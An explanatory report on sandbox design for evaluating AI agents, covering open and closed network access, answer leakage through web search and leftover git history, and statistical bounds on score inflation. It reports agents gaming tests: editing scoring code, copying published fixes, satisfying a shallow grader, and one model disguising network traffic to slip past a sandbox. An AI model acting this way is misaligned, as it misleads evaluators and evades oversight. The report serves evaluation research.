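# Sandbox isolation and realistic research tasks in evaluating AI agents

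## What is a sandbox, and what does research need from outside it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. The model writes a command, software runs the command on a computer, the output comes back as text, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hours. Companies and government institutes test agents by setting them programming or research tasks and scoring the result. Since an agent may run almost any code, evaluators confine it to a sandbox: a container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run, with set limits on what they can reach. (A container walls off some processes and files on a shared computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer.)

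A closed sandbox has no internet access and no storage shared with other runs, while an open sandbox gives the agent unrestricted internet access. Evaluators worry that a closed sandbox may understate what an agent can do, because research relies on code libraries, documentation, papers and data stored elsewhere. They also worry that an open sandbox may overstate it, because the agent can find the answer instead of working it out. A gap between an agent's open and closed scores can reflect both effects. Evaluators also isolate agents for security. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern.

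### One run, from image to score

A run starts from an image, a stored copy of a file system with an operating system, some software and the files for the task. The harness is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, sets its limits and collects its result. It starts a container from the image and passes the instruction to the model. In Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, a task is a folder. Harbor's *Task Structure* lists an instruction, a description of the environment, a test script, and a settings file with separate lines for processors, memory, disk, GPUs, time and internet access.

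*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness. Once the loop begins, the harness stops it after a maximum number of steps or a timeout. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the harness's two jobs separate names. An "agent harness" runs the loop, and an "evaluation harness" hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades.

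The model runs outside the sandbox. Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI publishes, also runs outside and sends commands in. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a manual page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes sandboxes that hold no key to the model, because a trusted program outside makes every call to it. An agent can work in a sandbox with no network because the testing software exchanges text with the model provider and sends only the commands into the sandbox.

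The run leaves a transcript, which records the agent's commands, tool results and written reasoning, and a result, such as edited code or a trained model. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, turns the result into a score. Harbor copies the test script into the container at run time and executes it, and the script writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, is stricter. Its harness collects only the files the task asked for, destroys the agent's environment, applies the files to a fresh sandbox and runs hidden checks there. Because outputs vary from run to run, Anthropic advises running each task several times, each from a clean start.

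### What evaluators can close

"Closed" can refer to several sandbox settings, most obviously network access. Harbor's *Network Policy* allows full access, no access, or access only to outside addresses on an allow-list. Task authors can choose a different option for set-up, the agent's working time and grading, so the harness can install the agent's software from the internet and then cut the connection.

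A sandbox's default network settings are easy to get wrong. METR's platform gives a sandbox no internet access unless someone asks for it. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for Inspect, the configuration that Inspect generates also cuts off the network. But a task author's custom configuration replaces the generated one, and Docker, the underlying container software, allows outbound access by default. The manual also warns that cutting off the container's network does not block a web search tool that runs outside the container, so an agent in a nominally closed sandbox can still search the web.

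File access is a separate concern from network access. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes a harness that gives the agent read-only access to only the public files listed for a task. A file that reveals the answer can spoil a test even when nothing leaks through the network. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file that included it by accident.

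Coding tasks can leak their answers through version history. Programmers usually keep code in git, a system that stores every past state of a project. Many coding tests take a real project, rewind it to a point before someone fixed a bug, and ask the agent for the fix. If the image still contains the later history, it also contains the fix. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, reports that all four agentic benchmarks the developers used were open to cheating to some degree, through leftover git history or web search. The developers removed the history from the affected images before running their own tests.

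Package installation is a kind of network access that evaluators often treat separately. When a programmer runs `pip install`, a server called a package registry, such as PyPI, sends the library. Agents in *FDE-Bench* can reach only package registries, through a proxy that logs the traffic. The harness in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* has every package installed beforehand and no network access afterwards.

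Shared storage is any disk, folder or database that more than one run can use, whether by design or by oversight. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts.

Limits on processors, memory and time don't block any source of information, but they do affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports differences of several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, set the limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing limits that left the scores unchanged. A comparison between an open sandbox and a closed one needs the same limits in both, or the difference in scores will partly reflect the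 limits.

Evaluators can set each of these independently, and real designs mix them. *FDE-Bench* limits the agent to registries but gives its grader's software builds unrestricted access. On METR's platform, the agent can have full internet access while a neighbouring container with the hidden tests has no network access.

### A small research task, step by step

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asks agents with internet access to fine-tune a small language model, meaning train it further on new examples, and measure the improvement. Each agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. In one condensed transcript from the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 works on improving the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions.

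An agent with this job may first have to install a training library. In a closed sandbox the install fails, so if the evaluator's image lacks the library, or has a version too old for the model, the agent must write the training code itself. In an open sandbox the install is routine and reveals little about how to do this task, but on a bug-fixing task it can reveal the whole solution. CAISI once ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs, with internet access so that agents could install packages. OpenAI's o3 used that access to download the newest version of the library it had to repair, and read the fix in the source code.

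Libraries change after a model's training data ends, so a documentation page may also help the agent. Without one, the agent can usually read the library's source on disk and try options until something works, but this is slow and uses up part of the ten hours. The page itself will rarely contain an answer to the task, but searching the web for it is risky because a search for an error message can also turn up someone's finished solution.

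The agent could learn from a paper which data and training settings worked for models of this size. Without access to it, the agent has only what its model retained from training and misses anything newer. Reading the literature is ordinary research practice for an open-ended task like this one, but if the task were to reproduce that paper's result, the paper would give away the answer. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* gives this as the reason for its closed design, since with internet access, solving a problem with a published solution becomes a matter of looking it up.

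A closed sandbox does the most harm by blocking the dataset download. With no data in the image and no network, an agent would have only examples it made itself to train on. In the transcript, the agent searched the web for a public collection of coding exercises and assembled 203,178 training examples. It also wrote a filter to discard any example that contained one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, because public coding data can include copies of the test problems.

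Some cases are harder to filter. Agents look for training data on Hugging Face, which also hosts test data. Rank and colleagues also use BFCL, a function-calling benchmark whose evaluation questions are on Hugging Face under the label "train". The site hosts finished models too, so an agent could download a version of the model that the model's makers had already tuned and submit it.

Smaller needs come up during the work. Training on the full dataset hit a time limit at 38%, after more than five and a half hours, and the agent started again with 20,000 examples. The next measurement crashed because a configuration file was missing, and the agent downloaded it from Hugging Face in the middle of the run. The tuned model finished at 37.3% on HumanEval, up from zero on an initial check of 20 problems. An evaluator who stocks a closed sandbox in advance could easily overlook such a file, and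 a run that failed without it would be little evidence of the agent's research skill. Whether evaluators can supply packages, documents and data without also supplying the answers is a separate problem.

Finally, the agent needs somewhere to save trained models, logs and scores. The sandbox's own disk will do for a single run if it is large enough. But a closed sandbox keeps nothing between runs, so the agent can't use a colleague's notes, a record of last week's failed settings or a half-trained model, all of which real research groups depend on. A store that other runs can write to would provide these, but it may also hold another agent's finished model for the same task.

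### Leakage, training contamination and grader gaming

Several of these steps risk leakage, which means that the agent obtains the answer, or material that gives it away, during the run by a route the test's designers did not intend. CAISI calls this "solution contamination". *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades leakage through web search by severity. In the mildest cases, the search results only point to pages about the benchmark. In more severe cases, the agent finds a page that contains the question or its source text but no answer, and in the most severe, it finds a page with both the question and the answer. Rank and colleagues use "contamination" for cases where an agent trains its model on test data, including data it downloads during the run.

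What counts as leakage depends on what the test is for. CAISI judges it by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt stated a rule or the model should have understood one. This seems right for judging a measurement, though it requires evaluators to say what they intended. In PostTrainBench, for example, downloading a dataset is part of the task, but it is leakage to use the same site and command to download the benchmark's own questions for training.

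Training contamination occurs before the run begins, when test material is included in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. No sandbox setting helps with this, because the model already contains the answer.

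In grader gaming, an agent exploits the way its work is checked to earn a high score without doing the intended task. CAISI describes a test in which OpenAI's gpt-4o had to knock out a server through a specific known flaw. Instead, the model sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader passed the attempt because it checked only whether the server was down.

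All of these can happen in the fine-tuning task. An agent might download the HumanEval solutions and train on them, which is leakage. Its own model might remember the solutions from training and write them into the data file, which is training contamination. Or the agent might edit the scoring code, as an OpenAI Codex agent did in an early version of PostTrainBench, which is grader gaming. All three inflate the score, but only the download needs the internet, so cutting the connection would not prevent the other two.

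## What can a gap between open and closed scores show?

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks in an open sandbox and 50 in a closed one. The missing 20 might be tasks it can do only with its usual resources, tasks it solved only by finding the answer, or a mix of both.

Let C be the agent's score in the closed sandbox and O its score in the open one. Let H be the score that the same agent would get with open access if it used that access only as the test's designers intended. Evaluators can measure C and O by running the agent in both settings. They can't observe H, because an agent with open access may find leaked material, and nobody can replay the run to see how it would have ended without the leak. But H can be added and subtracted on the right-hand side:

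O − C = (H − C) + (O − H)

H − C is the access gain, the part of the score that comes from legitimate use of outside resources. O − H is the leakage inflation, the part that comes from leakage. The two add up to the gap, O − C, whatever the value of H, so H can't be worked out from the gap alone. A gap of 20 points could be an access gain of 20 with no leakage, no access gain with 20 points of leakage, or any split in between. It could also be an access gain of −5 with 25 points of leakage, if browsing wasted the agent's time. Even a gap of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because losses from distraction could offset it.

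Running more tasks would not show how the gap divides. The economist Charles Manski, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. The invented example has both. With 100 tasks run once in each setting, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, if the two sets of runs are independent. A thousand tasks would cut the margin to about 4 points, but the identification problem would remain. H is what *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls "partially identified", meaning that the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

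Measuring a leak's effect directly requires an experiment in which the evaluator controls who sees the answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this for training contamination. It used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one. Two versions of each model were trained on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so every task had a result with exposure and one without. The training data repeated the answers many times, yet exposure raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Those figures don't carry over to an agent that finds an answer during a run, because such an answer is much easier to use. But they show that exposure to an answer and its effect on the score are separate quantities.

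### Bounds from flagged runs

Transcripts provide some of the missing information. Suppose a reviewer reads every successful run from the open sandbox and flags those in which the agent obtained leaked material. Let f be the share of successes that are flagged. The successes then divide into O(1 − f) unflagged and fO flagged.

If the reviewer caught every leak, the agent earned the unflagged successes honestly, so H is at least O(1 − f). The flagged successes are uncertain: without the leak, the agent might have solved all of those tasks or none. If leaked material never turns a success into a failure, the agent would also have failed honestly on the tasks it failed in the open sandbox, and H is at most O. Together these give

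O(1 − f) ≤ H ≤ O

Manski describes the same reasoning for surveys in which some people don't answer. The analyst keeps the known answers and lets the missing ones take any possible value. Here the missing answers are the honest results on the flagged tasks.

If we also assume that honest access never hurts, then H ≥ C. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates it with a treatment that harms nobody. H is then at most O and at least the larger of C and O(1 − f).

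In the invented case, C is 50, O is 70, and the reviewer flags 25 of the 70 successes. So f is 25/70, or about 0.36, and O(1 − f) is 45. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each narrows the range:

| Assumptions so far | H | Access gain | Leakage inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked material never costs a success | 70 or less | 20 or less | 0 or more |
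| The reviewer also missed no leaks | 45 to 70 | −5 to 20 | 0 to 25 |
| Honest access also never hurts | 50 to 70 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |

In the last row, the flags make no difference because the closed score of 50 is already a higher floor than the 45 unflagged successes. C and O alone would have given the same range, 50 to 70. Flags narrow the range only when there are fewer of them than points in the gap. If the reviewer had flagged 8 successes, H would be at least 62, so at least 12 of the 20 points would be access gain.

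Comparing the two settings task by task can also help. Suppose the agent also solved 12 of the 25 flagged tasks in the closed sandbox. If honest access doesn't hurt on any individual task, the agent could have solved those 12 without the leak, and H is at least 57. Results vary between runs, so an evaluator would want to run each task several times before relying on this bound.

Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, a web-searching agent from Alibaba, on medical questions with search on and off. On the MedXpertQA benchmark, search raised accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6%, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer on only 23 of 2,450 questions. If only explicit answers count as leaks, leaks explain at most about 1 of the 12 points, and at least 11 are access gain. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, but the agent retrieved explicit answers on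 about a quarter of the questions. Leaks could therefore explain the whole increase, and these figures can't show how much of it is access gain.

Leaks can also be common but have little effect on the score. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Counting those 60 as failures would give a score as low as 39%, far too low for an agent that gets 97% without search. If search without leaks would not have lowered the score, leakage added at most two points. Coding agents show a similar mismatch. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that an auditing model flagged 63% of one agent's successes, while the agent's score fell by 14.1 points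 in a restricted sandbox.

Evaluators usually want a single corrected score, but every way of producing one adds an assumption. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. In the invented case, the score is 70% without correction, 45% if the runs with cheating are marked as failures, and 60% if they are discarded, which leaves 45 successes in 75 tasks.

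Marking the 25 tasks as failures is a reasonable penalty for breaking rules, but using those marks to estimate H assumes that the agent could have solved none of the tasks honestly. Discarding the tasks assumes that the agent would have solved them honestly at the same rate as the rest. This resembles the assumption that data are "missing at random", which Manski considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It seems doubtful here too, since an agent may look for answers mainly when it is stuck.

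The range can also make agents hard to compare. If a second agent scores 65 in the open sandbox with no leaks, its H is 65. The first agent's H could be anywhere from 50 to 70, so we can't tell which agent is better at the intended task, even though the first would rank higher on a leaderboard. CAISI's *Background* treats this as a fairness problem, because a loophole penalises models that stay closer to the intent of the instructions.

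### When the assumptions fail

Missed leaks make the floor too high. Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human labels on one medical benchmark and found that it caught 83.3% of explicit answer leaks. At that rate, 25 correct flags would imply about 30 leaks, and the floor in the invented case would drop from 45 to 40. The rate is rough, since the detector found explicit answers at only ten steps on that benchmark. Hamin and Edelman, reporting for CAISI, found successes through leaked solutions in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 0.1% of logs from SWE-bench Verified. They describe these figures as lower bounds.

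False flags do less harm to the bounds because they lower the floor, which widens the range but leaves it correct. About 5% of the answer leaks that Wang and colleagues' detector flagged on MedQA were false. For calculating bounds, a reviewer that flags too much is safer than one that flags too little. CAISI made a similar choice when developing its automated reviewers, starting with "overzealous" ones and having people weed out the mistakes. An evaluator who fails every flagged run has to be more careful about false flags, because each one removes an honest success.

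Honest access can also lower an agent's score. The agent might use up its time reading, follow documentation for the wrong version of a library, or install an update that breaks working code. H could then fall below C, and the evaluator would have to go back to the wider range in the table, where the access gain may be negative. A higher open score doesn't rule this out, because leakage may have more than offset the loss.

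Leaked material does not always help either, and H can exceed O if it causes failures. Wang and colleagues noticed that some websites list the options of an exam question in a different order, which at first led the agent to the wrong choice. When the agent found a MedQA question's context without its answer, it was right 69% of the time, against 88% when the search results only pointed to pages about benchmarks. This is weak evidence of harm, since the lower figure covers only 16 questions and harder questions probably prompt more searching. Looking for a leak may do more harm than the leak itself. CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes, and all the models it checked on Cybench tried guessing the secret string, always without success. An agent with a limited number of steps may use them up on such attempts and fail a task it could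 have solved.

C may contain leakage too. If the fix is still in the closed sandbox's git history, C can be higher than honest work would produce, and H may then be below C even though access helps. Training contamination can affect all three scores. A model that has memorized a task is likely to solve it in both sandboxes, so the task adds nothing to the gap. An old public benchmark may therefore show a small gap because the model has little left to look up.

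### What is the score supposed to measure?

An evaluator who knew H would still have to decide what it was evidence of. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity. They advise evaluators to measure only the intended ability and to test any side skills separately. In a closed sandbox, one such skill might be writing a substitute for a missing library.

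The same test result can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Math Olympiad problems. This is fair evidence that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Likewise, a closed score of 50 is good evidence that an agent can do half of such tasks with the materials in its image, but poor evidence that it would fail half of them with internet access.

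Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can lose construct validity. It may cover too little of the ability, as a closed sandbox does if "research ability" includes finding and using sources. Or its scores may depend on something irrelevant to the ability. This can make the test too hard, as when a knowledge test demands advanced reading skills or a closed sandbox lacks a package the task needs. It can also make the test too easy, as when a musician already knows the piece set for a sight-reading exam or an agent in an open sandbox can find a published answer. Messick holds that every assessment has both problems, so an evaluator can reduce them but shouldn't expect either sandbox to be free of them.

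External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a situational form of it, which is whether a test predicts performance in the real world or only under artificial laboratory conditions. An open sandbox gives the agent realistic access, because people at work use the internet. But many tests reuse problems that somebody has already solved, which makes them unlike a new bug or research question, whose solution isn't online yet. Closing the sandbox makes these problems more realistic by hiding the old solutions, but few researchers work without the internet.

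### When is a lookup leakage?

Research involves reading earlier work, so a test can't treat every lookup as leakage. An agent improving a small language model may find a paper on a good training method, and an agent fixing a bug may find the finished patch. The first lookup seems acceptable and the second does not, even though both agents found something that another person had worked out.

Besides the evaluator's intent, CAISI considers what would be available in the realistic setting. A researcher starting a project can read the published literature, but a programmer facing a new bug can't copy a patch that nobody has written. Finding a paper also leaves an agent with more work than finding a patch, which it only has to copy. It still has to judge whether the paper's method suits its model and data, write the code, work out why the first attempt failed and finish within the time limit.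 Success with the paper is therefore still evidence of research skill, while success with the patch is mostly evidence that the agent can search.

However, these verdicts can change with the claim being tested. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that access to material is contamination only when it lets a system achieve the score through something other than the claimed capability. If the claim is that an agent can invent training methods, a paper describing the method gives the answer away and leaves only the implementation to test. If the claim is that an agent can keep a company's software working, copying a published patch is legitimate, because a good engineer would check for one first and rewriting the fix from scratch would waste time.

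Hacking tests raise the same difficulty. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. CAISI's old instructions prohibited looking up any further details of the flaw. CAISI decided this was too broad, since human security researchers often download a program's source code to inspect it. The new rule allows the source code but not detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits. CAISI also counts FactorDB, a database of numbers and their factors, as a legitimate resource for cryptography puzzles. That is generous, because in some puzzles the factors may be most of the answer. Allowing FactorDB makes sense if the claim is about breaking codes with the usual tools, but much less if it is about mathematical skill.

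A medical example is harder to settle. PubMedQA consists of research questions drawn from articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Wang and colleagues report a 78% leakage rate for Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed. If the test is meant to measure reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, finding the article that states the conclusion makes the test invalid. But a doctor with a clinical question would want the agent to find that article, so if the test is meant to measure how well the agent answers such questions from the literature, the 78% looks more like a retrieval success rate.

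If leakage depends on the claim, an evaluator can wait for the results and then choose a claim that excuses them. Salaudeen and colleagues would allow part of this, since they accept that an imperfect measurement can still support a narrower claim. In the invented case, for example, the evaluator could still claim that the agent completed 70 tasks by one means or another. But the evaluator can't relabel the flagged runs afterwards and keep the original, stronger claim. Naming the ability and the permitted sources before the run would prevent that, though it wouldn't end all disagreement. Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant to an ability "tricky and contentious", and two outside coders who applied the categories of Angulo and colleagues often disagreed about whether leakage during a run was applicable.

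The bounds depend on the claim. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 flagged successes the agent found a method in a paper, and in the other 15 it found a finished solution. If the claim is about research that builds on the literature, only the 15 count as leaks. The floor for H rises to 55, so at least 5 of the 20 points are access gain and at most 15 are leakage inflation. If the claim is about devising the method unaided, all 25 count as leaks and H can be anywhere from 50 to 70.

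## How much do open sandboxes inflate scores on tasks with published answers?

Leakage should be worst on benchmarks built from problems with public solutions. SWE-bench Pro is a widely used example, with a public set of 731 tasks, each taken from a real change to an open-source project. The agent gets a description of what the new version must do, and hidden tests check the result. The original change is still on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, so an agent with internet access can usually find it.

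### What happened when Cursor restricted the sandbox

Jain, at Cursor, used a model to audit 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at Max, the highest setting for effort, or how much the model reasons and works before it stops. The auditor saw each task and transcript, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It flagged 63% of the successful runs.

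In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's git history. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the official solution.

Agents sometimes work out that a fix must already exist. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark of 300 tasks, came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the sandbox, but that copy already included the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

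Cursor then reran the benchmark with two restrictions. The harness replaced the project's git history with a single entry before the agent started and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to an allow-list of package registries, so agents could still install libraries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, which Cursor makes and sells, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. OpenAI's GPT models also generally had smaller gaps, between 1.1 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

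Gaps of this size can distort rankings and measures of progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 with the restrictions, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting with open access to last with the restrictions. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, and Jain recommends private tests like Cursor's own. But the results are unflattering to Cursor, whose own model, Composer, had the largest SWE-bench Pro gap in the study.

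### Could the agent have solved those tasks anyway?

Opus 4.8 Max must have been able to solve many of the tasks without the fixes it copied, because it scored 73% in the restricted sandbox. If it had needed the retrieved fix for every flagged success, it would have scored about 32%, since only 37% of its successes in the open sandbox were unflagged.

With open access, the agent solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and the auditor flagged about 401 of those because the agent had retrieved the fix. That leaves 236 unflagged successes and 94 failures. In the restricted sandbox, the agent solved about 534 tasks. Even if these included all 236 unflagged successes and all 94 earlier failures, the other 204 must have been flagged tasks, so the agent could solve at least half of the flagged tasks without retrieving the fix. If it failed the same 94 tasks again, it solved at least about three-quarters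 of the flagged tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct check, made while repairing the benchmark. A frontier model solved 351 tasks after copying the official solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%. The other 114 tasks are 15.6% of the benchmark, close to the drop that Cursor measured for Opus 4.8 Max. The model may have failed some of those 114 by chance.

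A fix could be "within reach" because the model remembered it rather than worked it out. Dan and colleagues point out that the public fixes are older than the models, so part of the 73% could be recall. Nobody has measured how much.

The 14.1-point fall includes both leakage inflation and any gain from honest access, because the restrictions also stopped the agent from reading documentation online and looking through the project's older history, which programmers often use to understand a bug. If honest access doesn't lower the score and the restricted sandbox has no leaks, the honest score lies between 73.0% and 87.1%, and leakage inflation is at most 14.1 points. The auditor's flags don't narrow this range, because the 32% floor is well below the restricted score of 73.0%.

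Even so, leakage probably explains most of the fall. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing under the same restrictions, which suggests that these tasks need little from the web once an agent can install packages. A newer model might make better use of documentation, but it would have to be much better at this to gain 14 points. The margin of error is about four points either way if Cursor ran each task once in each setting.

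The true inflation could exceed 14.1 points, because the restricted sandbox may also have leaked answers. It left package registries open, and a newer release of the project under test may contain the fix. Dan and colleagues blocked registries while the agent worked. In their tests, Google's Gemini disguised a request to a registry for the Go programming language as traffic to the model provider, but the sandbox refused it.

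Looking up the fix can also help an agent pass a faulty task. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose main defect was that the hidden tests depended on behaviour, names or files missing from the instructions. In one, the test required an application's name to appear as "Sample", but an agent that followed the instructions would produce "Sample.app". An agent that had read the original change would know the correct form. Points gained this way are still inflation from leakage, but losing them in a closed sandbox does not necessarily show that an agent is weak at programming.

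After repairs, 642 tasks remained. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them in a sandbox that could reach only the model provider, so open access could raise its score by at most 0.6 percentage points, however often the agent copied published answers.

### Leaks that need no network

Blocking network access would not have stopped the runs that took the fix from git history. Rewinding a project changes the visible files, but the later commits (saved states of the code) can stay in a hidden folder, where ordinary git commands will display them. Dan and colleagues write that this flaw was reported first in SWE-bench, the original benchmark in the family, and then in SWE-bench Pro.

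Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much the flaw adds to scores. They ran 13 proprietary models on SWE-bench Pro with the internet off, first using the published images and then using copies with the same code and older history but without the later commits. This comparison is cleaner than Cursor's because nobody fixing a real bug can read future commits. Access gain should therefore be close to zero, so any drop in scores beyond chance when the later commits are removed is leakage inflation.

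Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.7 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.3. The other ten models' scores changed by about a point or less, and some rose. The score of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Coder Next, which the researchers tested separately, fell by 14.4 points.

Gupta and colleagues also counted solved tasks in which the agent had displayed the exact commit with the fix. These made up 4.7% of all tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 lost more points than that, perhaps because the count misses other ways of reading the history. GPT-5.4 lost fewer, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

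SWE-bench Multilingual had a partial version of the same flaw. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a study of agent harnesses, the code that built the images removed later commits from Python projects but left them in projects written in other languages. Agents could find the fix using the number of a proposed change given in the task description. Removing the commits lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Each model had only one run per task, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

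The repair is simple. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later commits from their images, with follow-up work in early 2026, though Jain notes that Cursor's copies predated this. The research group Epoch AI makes its own repair by deleting all history after the date of the original bug report and allowing no network access (*SWE-bench Verified*). The nonprofit Center for AI Safety hides the whole history until grading and blocks five GitHub addresses (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch AI's method keeps the older commits that a programmer would normally have, so it removes less of the help that an agent could legitimately use.

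Evaluators have to close both routes, because an agent that loses one can use the other. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a developer of coding models, describes agents that turned to GitHub once the local git history no longer contained the answer. One tried to download the repository of Django, a web framework, and search its commits for a term from the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found a fix by searching the git history once for the bug report's number. The paper argues that a developer would reasonably do the same, so the fault is in a benchmark that supplies the answer along with the bug.

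### Smaller leaks in hacking puzzles and web search

CAISI's review of its own logs found far less leakage, even though its agents had internet access. Hamin and Edelman reported that agents used a leak and passed in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. The leaks CAISI detected therefore added at most 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points to the average scores.

Those averages include many models that had no leaks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two cases, both from OpenAI's o3, or 0.4% of its 498 tasks. The model installed a newer release and also read newer code directly on GitHub. On Cybench, GPT-5 succeeded with an online solution three times and o3 once, while none of the older or weaker models did. CAISI also checked for the git history flaw and found that Claude Opus 4 had opened some later commits, but never the official fix for its task.

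Answers also leak when search agents find copies of the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA.

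When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, access to the site added only about half a point to an overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, though that can still matter at the top of a leaderboard. The true figure may be higher, because the detector recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name.

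The same researchers also limited searches to pages older than the benchmark. Such pages can't contain a copy of the test, so this setting gives a rough estimate of how agents would score without finding the published answers. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the agents scored lower than with unrestricted search but well above their scores with no search, so much of the benefit of searching was access gain. The estimate is rough because Perplexity's date filter relies on information that some pages lack, and because the limit also removes legitimate sources published later.

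Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found larger effects on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long, difficult web searches. They compared five open-weight search agents with and without a filter that blocked known hosts of benchmark data and any search or address containing a benchmark's name. The rest of the web stayed open, so the agents lost little legitimate access. Leaks occurred in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs, and overall accuracy fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points with the filter on.

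These results show how a leakage rate turns into inflation:

leakage inflation = share of tasks with a leak × fall in accuracy on those tasks when the leak is closed

Answers leaked to the agent Agents-A1 on 11.2% of questions. With the filter, its accuracy on those questions fell by 45 points, from 91.6% to 46.5%, which accounts for the 5.1 points it lost overall. Answers leaked to Apodex-mini on 3.3% of questions, but its accuracy on them fell by only 5 points, so its overall score barely changed. In Cursor's study, the flagged successes made up 55% of all tasks. If they account for the whole 14.1-point fall, the agent failed about a quarter of those tasks once it could no longer access the fixes.

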